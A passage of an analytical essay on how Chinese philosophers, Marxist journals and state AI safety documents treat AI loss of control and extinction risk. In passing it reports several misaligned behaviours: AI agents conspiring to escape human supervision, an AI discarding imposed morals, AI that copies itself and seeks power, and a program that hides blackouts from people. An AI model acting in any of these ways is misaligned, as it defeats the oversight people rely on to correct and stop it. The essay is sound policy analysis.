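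The first entry, by Zhai and Peng, is the most surprising because it appeared in *Academic Frontiers*, which belongs to the publishing group of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. If the authorities had banned any opinion about AI and human extinction, it would probably have been Zhai and Peng's.

Articles in *Marxism Research* mention machines that turn on people only in passing. Wang Shuixing's 2021 remark about a hostile AI is a hypothetical objection to building one. Xiao Feng's later paper in the journal, *From the Machine Paradox to the Intelligence Paradox* (2021), which is not in the table, mentions the fear of enslavement only in a footnote. But in January 2026 the academy's website republished Yang Qingfeng's article, including its discussion of human extinction, in a section called "the Chinese school" (中国学派). The editors evidently did not consider the subject foreign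 or disreputable.

### Han Shuifa's answer to extermination

Han thinks people panic about superintelligence because they compare an AI that keeps improving with a human race that doesn't change. But humans have always changed, and he expects gene editing, implants and brain-computer interfaces to change them further.

To show how odd it would be to stop now, he imagines the earliest modern humans having today's worries. They would have refused to cook, because cooked food would change their bodies and produce a few unusually clever people, making everyone less equal. They would have refused to build houses for fear of losing their culture, and to wear clothes because clothes would upset their ideas of beauty and give the wearers an unfair advantage in cold places. He thinks anyone proud of civilization has to be glad that they did not think this way.

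The story is a good answer to those who believe human nature should never change. Han has in mind the German philosophers Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas, who objected to much of genetic engineering. The story is a weaker answer to the fear of superintelligence, because cooking and clothes could not turn against their inventors.

Han also argues that AI improves only because people do, so if people stopped developing today, AI would stay at its current level and threaten nobody. This argument holds only while AI depends on people to improve it. Han himself discusses the view that a general AI could go on perfecting itself, and such an AI could improve even if people stopped developing.

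Even if people keep developing, they may not keep up with AI. Suppose that gene editing makes each generation 10% more capable than the last, that a generation takes 20 years, and that AI becomes 10% more capable every year. After 60 years, people would be about 33% more capable, while AI would be about 300 times as capable. These figures are invented, and nobody can really measure ability on a single scale, but they show how people could fall far behind even if both sides evolve. Brain implants might work faster, but Han warns that someone could build a back door into an implant and control its owner's brain directly, which would be another way of dominating people.

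As a safeguard, some researchers hope to give AI human morals before it becomes powerful. Han replies that an AI able to copy itself could also upgrade the program that people had forced on it, and might discard those morals.

He is somewhat reassured by the thought that artificial agents would need one another. People acquire knowledge by working together, so he expects a humanlike AI to belong to a society too. He cites the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, who dismissed as science fiction Bostrom's idea that a single superintelligence might control the world. But a society of AI systems could be just as dangerous as a single one. Yang Qingfeng reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, worries that AI agents might conspire to escape human supervision.

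Han argues from Kant and evolution, not historical materialism. He even lists "class oppression and liberation" with the Christian God and Freud's theory of instincts as concepts that literary humanists have used to explain a modern world they found less and less satisfying. That sentence was published, so the editor probably did not require every article to follow the official framework.

Han's vocabulary also leaves open whether machines can be subjects, the question that divides the Marxists. Chinese writers often translate "agent" as 代理, which suggests someone who acts on another's behalf. Han finds this inaccurate and writes 人工自为者, roughly "an artificial being that acts for itself". He adds that a machine would hardly deserve the name if people controlled and supplied everything it needed to exist.

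### Loss of control in state documents

Chinese officials were writing about control of AI before most of these papers appeared. In June 2019 a national expert committee published *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, which includes among its eight principles that AI should be safe and controllable. The office that promotes the national plan for developing AI had set up the committee, so the work on control began as part of the effort to develop the technology.

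The same committee issued ethical norms in September 2021 that require people to be able to stop an AI system at any time and AI to always remain under human control. The government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 describes some AI risks as hard to foresee and calls for more controllable technology. Almost any government could agree with these positions, and none of them requires an opinion on whether a machine could want to escape.

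The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (the "Safety Framework") is more specific. TC260, a committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI, released the first version in September 2024. That version already covered the extreme case in which AI develops self-awareness beyond human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

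Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the Cyberspace Administration, China's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the project. Universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) says the Chinese government itself drafted Version 2.0 with these outside experts.

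China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes the drafters' warning that "it cannot be excluded" that AI will make a sudden leap. Tsinghua University's security research center, CISS, describes the same danger in more detail, saying that an AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, with the risk of "competing with humanity for control". Yuan ruled out this possibility in 2021, arguing that AI cannot practise.

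Version 2.0 also proposes that people "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages, and it suggests circuit breakers and a one-click control for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. His examples were weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behavior.

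Liu Haijun described a danger at least as great, but blamed it on capitalist competition. The Safety Framework does not make the danger depend on capitalism. It is addressed mainly to Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, so officials evidently think that a machine could escape control in China too. In this respect they have gone further than most of the Marxists.

The drafters also ask regulators to grade each system by how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. They leave out who owns it, which Yuan thought ultimately decides whether AI does more good or more harm.

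They still use Marxist language. In the passages that China Daily quotes, they write that AI is changing the "forces and relations of production", and that the value of labor weakens as capital, technology and data become more important. They probably mean that employers need fewer workers, not that Marx was wrong about the source of value. But they describe a problem that AI creates in any economy, including China's, whereas Liu Haijun blamed unemployment on private ownership.

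It is harder to judge how seriously the Chinese state takes all this. Sheehan and Singer point out that version 2.0 is not binding and covers nearly thirty risks. China's binding rules on AI have so far mainly served to control politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect this to change. They also think that China currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks. But officials turned parts of the first version into technical standards within about a year, so the document is more than a gesture for foreign readers.

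In January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute that advises the government on industrial policy, made an economic case for safety in its *Blue Book on AI Safety Governance* (人工智能安全治理蓝皮书). The book compares the State Council's campaign to spread AI throughout society to a flywheel, in which new technology finds uses and the uses lead to newer technology. It argues that the industry cannot achieve lasting, high-quality growth without a "safety core" embedded in the flywheel, which a company could accept without believing that AI might ever become self-aware.

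Tsinghua CISS also defines loss of control in a way that avoids the philosophers' dispute over whether machines can be subjects. Under its definition, a system is out of control if it does not pursue the objectives people intended, or if people can no longer supervise it and intervene effectively. A power company's program that hides blackouts would meet this definition without being a subject. Chinese policy experts therefore already have a way to discuss loss of control that Yuan's argument does not affect.

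### Doctrine, conviction and distrust of the West

Doctrine is the most obvious explanation for the caution of *Marxism Research*, although a Marxist can accept Marx's texts and still believe that machines are dangerous. Wang Shuixing had written that AI's complete replacement of human labor would refute the foundations of Marxism, so the editor of a Marxist journal has some reason to prefer authors who avoid that conclusion. But Sun Weiping used Marx's concept of alienation to argue that AI might enslave people, and Wang Xingfu, a specialist in Marxism, compared AI to a tiger cub.

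Marxist doctrine seems to influence what these philosophers blame for a catastrophe more than how large a catastrophe they predict. An author in *Marxism Research* can predict the end of humanity, as Liu Haijun does, as long as capitalism is the cause. Blaming capitalism also makes the prediction less useful in China, because readers there may conclude that the problem is somebody else's.

These authors may also simply believe what they write. Writing about Soviet-type regimes, Lei distinguishes between the Marxism a state enforces from above and the Marxism people believe from below. Readers can't tell from a published paper which of the two its author is expressing, because a convinced Marxist and a cautious careerist might write the same sentences.

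Marxists outside China are a useful comparison because the Party does not guide them. Ian Wright and George Caffentzis also deny that machines create value, so a Chinese philosopher could reach this conclusion without pressure from the Party. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors think an AGI could create value, which suggests that Marxists disagree on this question when they are free to. But all of these writers were discussing profit, not extinction, so they are better evidence about the economic side of the Chinese debate than about the side concerned with extinction.

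Party influence more plausibly explains the claim that China's socialist system already protects it from AI. The claim appears in several of the Chinese papers and suits the government, and the arguments for it are weak. Wright and Caffentzis could not have made a similar claim, though, because they live in capitalist countries and oppose capitalism. Chinese Marxists who have settled abroad would be a fairer comparison. If they also believed that socialism protects China, conviction would be a better explanation than Party influence.

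Wang Shuixing's complaint about scholars who follow Western discourse suggests another motive for dismissing warnings of catastrophe, which is distrust of Western ideas, since the best-known warnings came from Hawking, Bostrom and other Western authors. But when Wang warns against relying too heavily on immature AI in his 2022 paper, he cites the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks that people give AI too much autonomy before they understand its weaknesses. He also cites Anthony Giddens, Francis Fukuyama and Lewis Mumford. He seems willing to use Western sources he agrees with, so his distrust is probably more a justification for his opinion than the cause of it.

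### Departments, grants and industrial policy

Academic departments explain more of the difference between the journals. Han, Zhai and Zhao work in philosophy, while Yuan and Wang Shuixing belong to schools of Marxism, where lecturers usually have to publish in Marxist theory to get promoted. If a lecturer there submits a paper arguing that a badly designed AI could kill everyone, whoever owned it, the reviewer may find it convincing and still ask what it adds to Marxism. Reviewers in other fields also expect papers to contribute to their discipline, so this objection would not suggest censorship.

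Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun are exceptions. They teach in a school of Marxism, yet they argue that technology has replaced capital as the main force in social life. They manage this by presenting their argument as a history of capitalist production, which a Marxist reviewer would recognize as relevant.

State funding is a weaker explanation, because it supports authors with very different attitudes to disaster. The National Social Science Fund paid for the project behind Wang Shuixing's 2021 and 2022 papers. It also supported Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School who wrote *From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance* (从二阶防控到四阶规避, 2025).

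Weng asks how China can avoid an AI "Chernobyl accident", an interesting comparison from the Party's own school because the Chernobyl reactor belonged to a socialist state. Weng thinks earlier researchers concentrated on how an accident happens and its effects, and neglected the people responsible and the harm to later generations. He wants regulators to set safety thresholds, prepare for the worst case and build in redundancy, so that one failed part does not bring down the whole system.

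The titles of the two funded projects suggest that the fund may influence researchers more subtly, by shaping what they write about without telling them what to conclude. Wang Shuixing's project was a study of "information civilization" from a Marxist perspective, which requires explaining what Marx contributes. Weng's was about the law of national security, which is hard to discuss without discussing disasters. Researchers can also call such work "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a phrase that Xi Jinping often uses for preparing for the worst.

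Industrial policy gives philosophers a reason to be optimistic about AI whatever their theory. Near the beginning of his 2022 paper, Wang Shuixing quotes Xi's description of AI as the lead goose of the present technological revolution. He then says that explaining AI's benefits for human development will help to correct the public's understanding of AI, promote its development and strengthen belief in Marxism. These are odd aims for a paper that is supposed to find out whether AI is good for people, because an author who wants the public to accept a technology has a motive to call its worst risks unrealistic.

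But the government wants AI to succeed in every department, so this wish does not explain why philosophers in *Social Sciences in China* were more willing to discuss extinction. It is also not specific to Marxism, since any government that has spent a lot on AI will prefer to hear that the money was well spent.

### Forbidden topics and unrewarded ones

A topic is forbidden if editors may not print it or if officials punish people who write about it. It is unrewarded if people are free to write about it but get no grants, jobs or promotions for doing so. Alienation under socialism was a forbidden topic, at least for a time, in 1983, when Wang Ruoshui lost his post. The authorities still forbid some topics. In 2017, at a Chinese importer's request, Cambridge University Press blocked readers in China from about 300 items in *The China Quarterly* on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the killings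 around Tiananmen Square in 1989. It later reversed the decision.

Chinese philosophers are not forbidden to write about human extinction through AI. State bodies published the articles by Han, Zhao and Yang Qingfeng, and officials discuss machines that escape control in their own documents. But the topic may do little for a philosopher's career. Yang writes that only a handful of scholars, such as Hinton and Bostrom, treat superintelligence as a political problem, and that most people consider it a media fantasy. A young philosopher whose colleagues also consider it a fantasy has a good reason to choose another subject.

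The writers in the table who take superintelligence most seriously are mostly established professors. This may be because work on the topic does not help a career, which matters less to senior scholars. But the evidence for this is weak, since leading journals tend to publish senior scholars on any subject.

Philosophers may well be forbidden to make the narrower claim that the Party's leadership or its AI policy is itself a danger to humanity, and none of the ten papers makes it. Among the philosophers discussed so far, Wang Xingfu comes closest. He argues that AI could make a tyranny permanent, but he writes about tyranny in general. He may have had no particular government in mind, or he may have expected readers to infer one.

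Nobody can settle this from published papers, because they do not show what editors rejected or what authors decided not to write. Suppose 20 philosophers in one country want to argue that AI may escape human control. Ten don't write the paper because they think it would harm their careers, editors reject five papers, and the other five are published. In another country, only five philosophers want to make the argument, and editors accept all their papers. A reader of the journals would find five papers from each country.

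The papers that are free to read are not a random sample either, because journals and universities make only some articles free online, and articles by well-known authors are easier to find. One man wrote two of the four papers from *Marxism Research* in the table, so including a single author who is more skeptical or more alarmed could noticeably change the overall impression.

Researchers could learn more by asking editors what they turn down, or by comparing what philosophers say in lectures with what they publish. They could also check when papers came out. If official guidance matters a great deal, Marxists should have started writing more about loss of control after the first version of the Safety Framework appeared in 2024. Wang Yaqi's fear of a self-aware AI, expressed in a 2026 paper, fits this pattern. But ChatGPT also came out after Yuan wrote in 2021, and Wang Yaqi cites Hinton,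 so better AI or scientists' alarm could explain the change equally well.
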